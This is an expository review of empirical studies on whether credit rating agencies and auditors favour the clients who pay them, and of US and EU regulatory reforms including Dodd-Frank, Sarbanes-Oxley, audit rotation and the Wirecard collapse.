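Researchers have tried to use the long public record of credit ratings to measure how far agencies favour the clients who pay them. Experiments can show that assessors lean towards whoever hires them, but not how much this has changed real ratings. The studies compare each rating with an estimate of what it would have been without pressure from the client, such as another agency's rating of the same bond, the output of the agency's own model, or the same agency's treatment of the same borrower when a downgrade would have cost the borrower less. Most of these studies find that agencies do favour paying clients. The effect is usually modest for ordinary companies, but in some cases it was much larger for securities built from pools of loans.

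### The switch to issuer fees

S&P began charging issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's. Jiang and colleagues could therefore use Moody's ratings as a benchmark for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. If S&P's ratings had risen only because companies were getting safer, Moody's ratings of the same bonds should have risen too. S&P's rose by about 20 per cent of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The higher ratings cut yields by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

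The increase occurred only among bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern looks more like favouritism than a general improvement in S&P's information.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* nevertheless interprets the higher ratings as better informed. Companies that issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically later earned higher profits. Differences between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings were also associated with narrower gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices, which suggests that traders learned something from those differences. Neither study separates the effect of better information from the effect of leniency.

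### Agencies that investors pay

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that sells subscriptions to investors. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify default risk, even after the study accounted for Moody's preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies more accurately from safest to riskiest.

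Research on fraud points the other way. Huang, Wang and Pepa Kraft studied 177 accounting frauds between 1999 and 2018 at companies rated by both S&P and Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency. They tested whether adding each agency's downgrades and other negative actions improved a model that predicted fraud from accounting measures, share returns, analysts' recommendations and other market signals.

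| Change in the model's performance | Adding S&P's actions | Adding Egan-Jones's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | Up 2.5% | Up 1.01% |
| Honest companies flagged as fraudulent | Down 2.5% | Down 1% |
| Fraudulent companies missed | Down 1.8% | Up 0.8% |

These are small gains for a weak model. It initially classified only 54 per cent of companies correctly, and even with S&P's ratings it got more than 40 per cent wrong. The difference in timing is more impressive, with S&P taking its first negative action an average of 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones did.

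The two comparisons can both be right. An outsider can often see an ordinary business declining in its published accounts, but a fraudulent company has falsified those accounts. S&P's analysts visit companies, question their executives and read budgets and loan agreements under nondisclosure agreements. This access should help most when the public figures are false. Both comparisons are weakened by the fact that the agencies differ in more than who pays them. Rapid Ratings may simply have a better method than Moody's, and S&P may have better analysts than Egan-Jones.

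Ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants acting as raters tended to give ratings that suited their client's investment position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might have noticed it.

### When a downgrade costs the client money

Some companies borrow at an interest rate that depends on their credit rating. In February 2005 the Walt Disney Company arranged a $2.25 billion credit facility on these terms. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed Disney's rate, because the contract put both grades in the same band. A downgrade to A− would have raised the rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, adding up to $225,000 a year in interest.

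In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) used these uneven steps to study how agencies treat their clients. For a single loan, they could compare quarters when a downgrade would cost the borrower little with quarters when it would cost a lot. An agency that considered only credit risk would ignore this difference.

When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, rating agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to downgrade in a given quarter, a 26 per cent reduction. Among 100 borrowers over a year, that means about eight downgrades instead of ten. When agencies did downgrade, they took longer if the cost was high. They were especially reluctant when their own rating determined the interest rate and when the client was potentially more profitable.

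Herpfer and Maturana tested other explanations for the agencies' reluctance to downgrade borrowers for whom a downgrade would be expensive. They found the same reluctance after a collapse in commodity prices, which the affected companies could hardly have concealed. This suggests that the agencies were not failing to act merely because borrowers hid bad news more carefully. Companies that signed contracts making downgrades expensive did not do better afterwards, as they might have if their managers had signed out of confidence. Among borrowers with the same rating, those facing more expensive downgrades were closer to default on a standard measure. Herpfer and Maturana accept that each test result could have another explanation, but think it improbable that one alternative would explain them all.

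The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the risk of inflated ratings. They charged interest margins about 6 per cent higher when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them sooner. A year after a loan was made, much of the extra yield had disappeared from its market price, so the mutual funds and other investors who bought it received less compensation for that risk. This is roughly the division between sophisticated and trusting investors that Bolton and colleagues assumed in their model.

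Herpfer and Maturana's results are hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that only their ratings of complex securitised products were inaccurate. The loans in the study went to ordinary companies and were much simpler than mortgage securities.

### Large clients in structured finance

A bank that sells many structured deals can give an agency a lot of business or take it away. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) measured how much securitisation business each issuer shared with each of the three large agencies between 1999 and 2011. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76 per cent more business than Fitch, while the Royal Bank of Scotland split its business about equally between the two. If agencies reward their best customers, each issuer should get its best ratings from the agencies it gives the most business.

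To compare whole deals, Efing and Hau combined the ratings of each deal's layers into one score. They found the average extra yield that investors demanded at each grade, then weighted it by the size of each layer. A lower score means a better rating. If investors demand an extra 0.3 percentage points on AAA layers and 2 points on BBB layers, a deal that is 80 per cent AAA and 20 per cent BBB scores 0.64.

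The sample had 1,404 deal-agency pairs, covering 6,514 ratings. When an issuer and an agency shared one standard deviation more business, the deal's score was better by 41 per cent of the sample average. If the deal in the example were average, that improvement would be like raising its AAA share from 80 to about 95 per cent. The favours were larger for deals with many layers and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. This fits the theory, which predicts larger favours when products are hard to check and when few borrowers default.

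Efing and Hau controlled for late payments on the underlying loans, cash reserves, insurance and permanent differences between issuers. But an issuer has reason to send more deals to an agency that already rates them generously, so some of the link between business and ratings may reflect ratings shopping. The sample is mostly European, and only 52 of its 672 deals were North American, so we can't use it to measure the size of the effect in American subprime mortgages.

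Efing and Hau report that He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from issuers with a large market share. Some buyers evidently suspected that those issuers' ratings were generous. Efing and Hau also cite evidence that banks which gave an agency more securitisation work received better ratings from it on their own creditworthiness, so a client's business in one area can affect its ratings in another.

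### Ratings above the agency's own model

Agencies rate complex securities with models, but analysts can override the results. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses the data with which one of the three large agencies rated 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It compares the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have allowed to be AAA with the share actually sold as AAA.

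The AAA share of the CDOs was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the rating agency's model supported, and the agency had adjusted it upwards in 84 per cent of cases. The adjustments were largest for the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6 per cent and the agency approved 69.4 per cent. In the fifth with the highest results, the model already supported about 85 per cent and the agency added almost nothing.

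An analyst may have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang found that neither these nor other protections for investors could explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, a pattern that Griffin and Tang (2012) reported again in the published version of their paper. If the analysts had spotted strengths that the model missed, those CDOs should have had fewer downgrades.

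The agency also failed to apply its own definition of AAA. Of the AAA layers issued up to March 2007, only 1.4 per cent met the agency's published limit on the chance of default for that rating, and most of the rest met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed both its model and its limits, the layers sold as AAA would have been rated BBB on average. The difference was worth about $86 billion across the 916 deals at the prices of the time.

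These figures show that the ratings were too high by the agency's own standards, but not why. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found a link with commercial pressure. Agencies raised ratings above what their models implied when a competitor was using more lenient assumptions. "Catering" means that an agency compromises its own judgement to keep a client.

They also tested whether shopping alone could explain inflated ratings. If issuers had hidden the harsher of two honest opinions, AAA layers with only one rating should have done worse than those with two. Instead, the layers that both Moody's and S&P had rated AAA defaulted more often. Shopping seems to have mattered more at lower ratings. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, cites a study of mortgage securities which found that layers below AAA lost much more if they had a single rating than if they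 had several.

### Competition from Fitch

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, asked whether ratings of ordinary companies improved as Fitch, the third agency, grew stronger. Fitch grew quickly after new managers recapitalised it in 1989 and it merged with the British agency IBCA in 1997. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could test whether ratings by S&P and Moody's changed more in the industries where Fitch gained most.

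S&P rated about one company in five a notch higher where Fitch's share was one standard deviation higher. The effect on individual bonds was smaller, about one in 17. It was stronger for companies with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

The higher ratings matter more because they also distinguished strong companies from weak ones less well. In one of Becker and Milbourn's tests, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Ratings were also less closely related to bond yields when Fitch's share was high.

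Issuers shopping for favorable ratings can't easily explain this. S&P and Moody's rate practically all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't suppress a bad rating by refusing to pay for it. Companies that added a Fitch rating also tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, which would hide a harmful effect of competition rather than create the appearance of one. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch was strong, so defaults there were not harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition probably reduced the future profits that make a good reputation worth protecting.

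Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the result. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry features that might affect both. The evidence that Fitch's growth pushed up company ratings is therefore much weaker than the evidence on structured finance, where Griffin, Nickerson and Tang could see agencies departing from their own models.

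Competition may work differently in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which S&P's entry improved the quality of insurance companies' ratings, which had previously come mainly from one agency. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of share analysts. Investors pay indirectly for the share analysts' research they use and soon find out whether a forecast was right, whereas issuers pay for bond ratings, which may take ten or twenty years to prove wrong.

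### Analysts and their future employers

An analyst's interests may differ from the agency's, though most of these studies treat an agency as having a single interest. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had been rating, and compares their ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of the other companies they covered.

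That contrast makes it unlikely that the analysts were simply optimists. It also shows why changing who pays the agency would not be enough, since an analyst at an investor-funded agency could still hope for a job at a company the agency rates. A cooling-off period would address this problem more directly.

### The case that ratings still worked

Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute think tank, argues that issuer-paid ratings remained informative even in the markets that failed. Mandel compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs from 2006 with the securities' defaults over the next ten years, and found that those with higher original ratings defaulted less often.

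This is a defence against the charge that the ratings were worthless, but it does little to answer the charge that they were inflated. If 10 per cent of AAA bonds, 40 per cent of BBB bonds and 80 per cent of B bonds default, the ranking is perfect, but a pension fund that bought the AAA bonds as almost riskless has still been misled. Regulations tied to particular grades also stop working as intended if the meaning of a grade changes, even when the order of the grades is right.

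Ospina and Uhlig offer a stronger defence because they looked at the money investors received. AAA mortgage securities without government backing earned an average of about 2.4 to 3.3 per cent a year, depending on the assumptions about payments still to come. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 3 to 4 per cent in 2008. Investors in the average AAA security therefore did somewhat worse than they would have in government bonds, but did not lose most of their money. However, some groups of lower-rated securities lost almost all their value, and the study doesn't cover CDOs.

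Becker and Milbourn cite a study of Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, before the boom, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest. That fits the theory that an agency's honesty depends on what it is rating and how much it stands to lose.

### Registration, liability and reliance

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 gave the SEC authority over how agencies register, keep records and report their finances, as well as more general oversight powers. The SEC issued its first rules under the Act in June 2007, about a month before the mass downgrades began, so they came too late to affect the ratings issued during the boom.

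The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further, removing an exemption that had protected rating agencies from investors' lawsuits under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It also created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC to examine the agencies every year, and ended their exemption from the rule against selective disclosure. Section 939A of Dodd-Frank ordered federal regulators to replace references to ratings in their rules.

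In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) argues that regulators undid most of these reforms. Partnoy says that the SEC "gutted" the provisions on liability and selective disclosure, and that agencies sued by investors still argued that their ratings were protected speech. The annual examinations found many failures, some in the same mortgage-related areas as before the crisis, but led to little punishment. The published reports don't name the agencies responsible, so breaking the rules doesn't damage an agency's reputation.

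Partnoy had warned about the agencies' CDO models before 2007 and has long argued that ratings are valuable mainly because regulations require them, so this is a critic's account. But later events support the complaint about continued reliance. Mandel points out that when the Federal Reserve set up an emergency programme to buy corporate bonds in 2020, its rules used the major agencies' ratings to determine which bonds it could buy.

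*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies gave companies lower ratings after the Act. They also issued more warnings of defaults that never happened, and investors learned less from their downgrades. An agency that fears a lawsuit over a generous rating, but not over a harsh one, can protect itself by lowering all its ratings. These changes were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share, where Moody's and S&P probably had the most valuable reputations to protect.

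Huang and Wang found that S&P became better at detecting fraud after 2008 while Egan-Jones did not, and they attribute the improvement to the greater legal risk that S&P faced. Herpfer and Maturana, by contrast, found that agencies' reluctance to impose costly downgrades stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016 and did not weaken after S&P and Moody's settled with the government.

All three findings can be true at once. Suppose an agency lowers every company's rating by half a notch but still rates its best clients half a notch higher than they deserve relative to other companies. Its average rating falls, but the favouritism does not change. Penalties for inflated ratings can therefore make an agency more cautious without making it treat its clients equally. Better fraud detection is separate from both effects, because it depends on how thoroughly analysts investigate.

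### The plan to assign agencies

Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed a more direct remedy during the debate on Dodd-Frank. A board would choose which agency rated each structured-finance deal. Issuers would still pay for the rating, but they could no longer pick a lenient agency or threaten to take their next deal elsewhere. The idea resembles the platform Mathis and colleagues had proposed.

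The final Act gave the SEC two years to look for an acceptable alternative instead of putting the plan into effect, a change that Franken called a "downgrade", according to GlobalMarkets' *Credit Rating Agencies*. In 2012, Congress's audit office listed seven possible ways to pay agencies, several of them untried. In late 2019 and early 2020, an SEC advisory committee was still discussing whether another way of paying agencies would work better.

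Some opponents thought the plan addressed the wrong problem. Paul Coughlin, a senior executive at S&P, told GlobalMarkets that no evidence showed the business model had caused the mistaken mortgage ratings, since the rest of the financial world had made the same mistake. In 2015, S&P admitted that business considerations had affected its CDO model, which makes that position harder to defend.

Mandel objects on more practical grounds that an agency that receives work at random has little reason to do it well, because a careful rating brings in no more business than a careless one. Someone must therefore decide which agencies deserve to stay on the list. Defaults are the obvious test, but they take a whole credit cycle to appear. Admitting any agency with enough qualified staff would be quicker but wouldn't reward accuracy. A government that controlled the list could also punish an agency for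 downgrading the government's debt.

Rechecks like those in Gujarat could catch an analyst who ignored the published method, but nobody can tell a month after the rating whether a thirty-year mortgage bond deserved its AAA. This is a serious problem for random assignment, but not a decisive one, because the existing system doesn't reliably reward accuracy either. Griffin and Tang's comparison of ratings with the agency's own model also shows that a supervisor with the right data could catch some inflated ratings long before any default.

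### Supervision in Europe

American lawmakers tried to reduce the official role of ratings, while European lawmakers focused on supervising the agencies. The European Union adopted a series of regulations between 2009 and 2013 and created the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in 2011 to supervise the agencies directly.

In *The impact of regulatory changes on rating behaviour*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues compared ratings before and after the new rules, using a sample of 12,469 layers of asset-backed securities issued between 1998 and 2018. They used the number of ratings on each security to look for shopping, and agreement between agencies to look for catering. Agreement can be a sign of catering because agencies working independently should sometimes differ, and an agency that raises its rating to match a more generous rival removes the difference.

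They found that catering seemed to have disappeared after the reforms. Some problems remained, and the trade publication Central Banking headlined its report *Credit rating agency failures continue despite EU reforms, paper finds*. The effect of the rules is also hard to separate from that of the crisis, because investors who had lost money on structured securities had reason to trust ratings less regardless of the law. Even so, the European result is more encouraging than the evidence from American loans, and it comes from the part of the market where the earlier favours were largest.

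### Ratings that few people can see

The latest dispute concerns private credit, meaning loans that companies negotiate directly with investment funds and other lenders instead of selling bonds to the public. Insurers have become large investors in it. They need to hold less capital against assets with better ratings, so an insurer may welcome a generous rating as much as the borrower does. Skreta and Veldkamp had identified the same incentive in funds that are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds.

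*The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit's Vulnerabilities* (Segram, 2026) cites research from Columbia Business School suggesting that privately rated bonds run into trouble twice as often as public bonds with the same grade. It also describes growing concern about private credit. Colm Kelleher, the chair of the bank UBS, warned in late 2025 of "ratings arbitrage" in the insurance industry. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the big agencies to ask whether they had been inflating ratings. In May 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, warned that private credit had not yet been through a long downturn.

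If that figure is correct, the same grade means different things in the two markets. This wouldn't prove that the agencies are inflating private ratings to please clients, because private borrowers may be harder to assess, or those with the most to hide may prefer a private rating.

In April 2026 ESMA began gathering evidence on two kinds of rating that the public can't see. Its *Call for Evidence On the restricted subscription and private credit ratings* (2026) defines a private rating as one that a client orders for itself and may share in confidence with no more than 150 people. European rules on rating agencies don't cover private ratings, and nobody may use them to satisfy a regulation.

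Restricted subscription ratings pose a harder problem for the regulator. A registered agency gives them only to selected subscribers who have a financial interest in the borrower and expect to use the ratings for regulatory purposes, but European law says that ratings meant for regulatory use should be public or open to any subscriber. ESMA asked how often issuers seek such ratings from several agencies at once and whether selective access encourages cherry-picking. It took comments until 31 May and planned to consider whether the rules needed changing.

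Keeping ratings private weakens the main argument for trusting agencies that issuers pay. Mandel defends the issuer-pays model largely because it makes ratings public, which lets investors, journalists and academics examine them every day. When only a few subscribers see a rating, fewer people can notice that it is too high. Researchers also lose their usual way of detecting inflated ratings, since nearly every study of them has compared an agency's published grades with something else.

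## What audit data show, before and after reform

Researchers can compare the grades that different rating agencies give the same bond. A company normally has only one auditor, though, and nearly every listed company gets a clean opinion, so researchers can tell little from the opinion about how thorough the audit was. They look instead for signs of a weak audit, such as odd patterns in the accounts, errors that companies later correct, or an auditor's failure to warn before a bankruptcy. Their results depend heavily on which sign they choose.

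### Consulting fees and the quality of accounts

In early 2001 American companies began disclosing how much they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used these figures to test whether companies that bought more consulting from their auditors had more questionable accounts.

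One measure was "discretionary accruals". Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it took in, and they usually have ordinary causes, such as customers who haven't paid their bills yet. Suppose a company reports $50 million of profit but $38 million of cash. A statistical model fitted to similar companies might predict a gap of $8 million, given the company's sales growth and equipment. The other $4 million is the discretionary part, which researchers treat as a possible sign that managers adjusted the figures.

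Frankel and colleagues found larger discretionary accruals at companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services. Those companies also more often reported profits that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, which managers have a strong motive to do. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed the opposite pattern.

But accruals that a model can't explain may be legitimate. A company that is growing fast or reorganising has unusual accounts and also needs more consultants. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, and most of the link between nonaudit fees and unexplained accruals disappeared. The rest came from companies whose accruals lowered their reported profits, whereas managers who want a lenient auditor usually want to report higher profits.

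DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked at "going concern" warnings instead of accruals. An auditor adds this warning to tell investors that a company may not survive the next year. Clients dread these warnings, so an auditor protecting its fees for non-audit work, such as consulting, should be reluctant to give one. Among companies in financial distress, the study found no significant link between non-audit fees and whether the auditor gave a warning. The researchers' explanation was that auditors had more to fear from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from losing the fees.

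*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that had restated their accounts with similar companies that had not, using auditors' fees for each type of service from 1995 to 2000. Fees for designing financial computer systems and for internal auditing had no significant link with restatements, although Congress had banned auditors from selling either service to audit clients before the paper was published. Companies that bought more tax services, which Congress left legal, restated less often. Fees for unspecified services had some link with restatements, and larger companies accounted for most of the significant results.

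None of these indicators measures independence directly. Restatements include only the errors that someone discovers. Going-concern warnings apply to companies close to failure, where an auditor is most likely to be sued and so has the most reason to be strict. An auditor could therefore be too lenient with a healthy client for years without affecting either indicator. Accruals cover every company, but they reflect ordinary business as well as manipulation.

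Averages can also hide a few bad cases. David Larcker used data from 2000 and 2001 covering more than 5,000 company-years, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do accountants who act as consultants take greater care or cut corners*. *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices, and Corporate Governance* (Larcker and Richardson, 2004) reproduced the link between accruals and the share of fees that came from non-audit work, but found that it held for only a small minority of the companies. However, companies that paid their auditors more in total tended to have smaller accruals.

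So the data from before 2002 are compatible with consulting fees having a small effect on audits, or a serious one at a few clients, but they don't support the common belief that these fees routinely bought lenient audits. Palmrose, one of Kinney's co-authors, went further, arguing that the SEC had used fee disclosure to suggest that large non-audit fees alone proved a lack of independence. Palmrose, who had sat on a panel on audit effectiveness during that dispute, called the episode a failure of the regulatory process. Palmrose was also the PricewaterhouseCoopers Professor of Auditing at the University of Southern California. Readers may weigh that tie under the appearance test, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

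Later evidence is less favourable to the audit firms. Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* describes a study by Beardsley, Lassila and Omer of 561 local audit offices from 2004 to 2013. When audit fees fell, offices concentrated more on selling other services, and their clients' restatements increased. The cause may be distraction more than favouritism, because partners who are busy selling tax advice have less time for audits. A ban on selling these services to audit clients would do little about that, since the office could still sell them to other companies.

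In 2019 the SEC alleged that PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had violated independence rules in 19 engagements for 15 listed companies by providing prohibited services, according to *Auditor Independence*.

### Opinion shopping and job moves

A company can't commission three audits and publish the best, but it can replace an auditor who is likely to give an unfavourable opinion. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, pointed out that early studies of this practice made the wrong comparison. They found that companies didn't get better opinions after changing auditors, which seemed to show that opinion-shopping failed.

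The effect of changing auditors is the difference between the opinion a company received and the one it would have received if it had made the opposite decision. Suppose 100 troubled companies change auditors and 40 of them then get an unfavourable opinion, but 55 would have got one from their old auditor. Changing auditors spared 15 companies an unfavourable opinion, even if only 10 in 100 of the healthier companies that kept their auditors got one.

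Lennox estimated what opinions British companies would have received if they had made the opposite choice about keeping or replacing their auditor, and concluded that unfavourable reports would have been more common. Some had left a strict auditor and others had kept a lenient one. The result depends on how well the model predicts opinions that were never written, and it can't show whether the rejected auditor was right. Still, it is the closest auditing evidence to that on ratings shopping, and it shows that a company can shop for a favourable opinion even when it publishes every opinion it gets.

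The evidence on auditors who take jobs with their clients is mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director had larger unexplained accruals and were more likely to just meet analysts' forecasts. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such problem among companies that had hired financial executives from their auditor. A company may hire its former auditor because it wants a friendly contact at the audit firm, or because it wants a finance chief who already understands the books. Both studies look at what happened after the move, whereas the ratings study found that analysts did favours before it, while they were still hoping for the job.

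### When auditors reviewed one another

Before 2002 the main check on American audit firms was peer review. Every three years, one firm examined another's procedures and a sample of its audits, and gave an opinion on them. The profession paid for both the reviews and the Public Oversight Board, which supervised them. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether the large firms were obeying independence rules, but the professional body that funded the board refused to pay for them.

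Andersen, Enron's auditor, did as much as anyone to discredit the peer review system. Within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte completed a review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. *The Accounting Profession* (GAO, May 2002), a report from Congress's audit office, examined peer review, the oversight board's independence and the profession's disciplinary process. Congress replaced the whole arrangement two months later.

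Peer review did have some value, however. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after a clean report and lost them after a critical one. They concluded that the reports carried credible information about which firms were better. This result can be reconciled with the Andersen review. Reviewers might have been willing to criticise small practices, and clients might have learned something from it, while large firms that reviewed one another had good reason not to give a failing report.

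### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the collapses of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act addressed several kinds of pressure on auditors.

| Subject | What the Act did | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Created the PCAOB to register, inspect and discipline auditors of listed companies | Auditors remained private firms competing for clients |
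| Side business | Banned auditors from selling audit clients most consulting, including systems design and internal auditing | Tax work, if the client's audit committee approves it |
| Familiarity | Made the lead and reviewing partners leave the audit after five years | The audit firm can stay indefinitely |
| Job moves | Barred a firm from auditing a company if a top executive had worked on that audit within the past year | Less senior jobs, and jobs taken after a year |
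| Hiring | Gave a committee of independent directors the job of appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor | The company still pays |

Hiring by the audit committee is the only one of these changes that affects who chooses the auditor. In Mayhew and Pike's laboratory experiment, auditors behaved better when investors chose them. But an audit committee is a group of directors, and managers still deal with the auditor every day. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, interviewed experienced auditors, many of whom said that management still drove decisions to appoint and dismiss them. Enron had an audit committee that met Andersen without managers present.

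The PCAOB's own funding is closer to what critics of client payment want. All but the smallest listed companies pay a compulsory fee, set according to their size, and so do the larger brokers and dealers. A company can't withhold the fee from an inspector it dislikes. But this pooled fund pays only for the people who check the auditors, and Congress did not extend it to the audits themselves.

### Rotating partners and firms

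Rotation may help because a new auditor could notice what the old one had grown used to, and because an auditor who expects a successor could be more careful. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found signs of both effects in China, where data were available on the corrections that auditors required before clients published their accounts. Auditors required more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first.

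American studies found weaker benefits from rotating audit partners. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found that companies discovered and announced more past errors after a new partner arrived, but did not find that new errors became less common. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used PCAOB data on individual audits and found little sign that a new partner's fresh look helped. A new partner from the same firm inherits the old partner's files and staff, and would have to embarrass a colleague to reverse a past decision.

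Replacing the whole firm removes that problem but is more expensive. Italy required it for decades. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming Italian auditors charged less than usual but worked more hours, and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first years after a change than later. The lower fees and longer hours fit DeAngelo's account of low-balling, in which a new auditor accepts a loss at first.

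The European Union adopted compulsory firm rotation anyway. Under rules agreed in 2014 and applied from June 2016, a listed company, bank or insurer must change its audit firm after ten years. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The rules also ban audit firms from providing a long list of other services to the companies they audit, and cap fees for the permitted ones at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. The United States considered compulsory rotation but dropped the idea.

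There is still little clean evidence on the European package. Its rotation rule, service ban and fee cap took effect together, and because of long extensions, some companies have not yet had to change audit firms.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020, four years after the European rules took effect. EY (Ernst & Young) had approved its accounts for about a decade. Wirecard said it held €1.9 billion in bank accounts in Asia. When EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, the company admitted the money probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency a week later.

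The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. Asking a bank for a balance is one of the most basic steps in an audit. Price Waterhouse had made much the same mistake with McKesson & Robbins's inventory in the 1930s.

Germany already had a public audit regulator, limits on consulting and a rotation rule, so Wirecard shows that a large fraud can survive all three. It is weaker evidence about whether they help on average. The case also slightly supports rotation. In late 2019, after newspaper reports of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, which was new to the company, to do a special investigation. By April 2020, KPMG had reported that it couldn't confirm that the money existed. Wirecard was paying KPMG too, so the source of the fee seems to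 have mattered less than the combination of a new auditor, a narrow question and a suspicious public.

In 2021 Germany removed the option to keep an auditor beyond ten years. Its audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

### Whether inspection made audits better

PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They read the files of selected audits and examine how the firm controls quality. If a firm fixes a weakness in its quality controls within 12 months, the criticism stays confidential. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes it.

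Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether investors trusted accounts more once inspections began. They measured trust by how far a share price moves when a company reports an unexpected profit or loss. For example, if a company's earnings beat analysts' forecasts by ten cents a share, its share price might rise by $1 if investors half suspect the figure is invented, and by $1.20 if they believe it. After inspections began, the response to a given surprise grew by almost 20 per cent, and the increase was concentrated among profitable companies.

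Investors might have trusted accounts more because of another part of the Act, or because companies had cleaned up their accounting after Enron. To rule out these explanations, Gipper and colleagues first compared American companies with foreign ones listed in the United States, which faced the same markets and most of the same law but whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. The increase wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors. It was stronger among companies exempt from the Act's new audits of internal controls, so those audits can't explain it.

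Smaller audit firms provided a cleaner test because hardly any of their first inspections coincided with another part of the Act. The PCAOB took three years to inspect them all, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditor it had already inspected with companies whose auditor it had not. The increase appeared again, though there were few companies in this group.

Investors' greater trust does not show that audits improved, since a regulator that achieved very little could still have reassured them. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz had been an economic adviser to it, although the PCAOB did not fund the study.

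*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Foreign companies that list in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing earnings. The two groups of auditors had looked similar before inspections began, and the difference appeared whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

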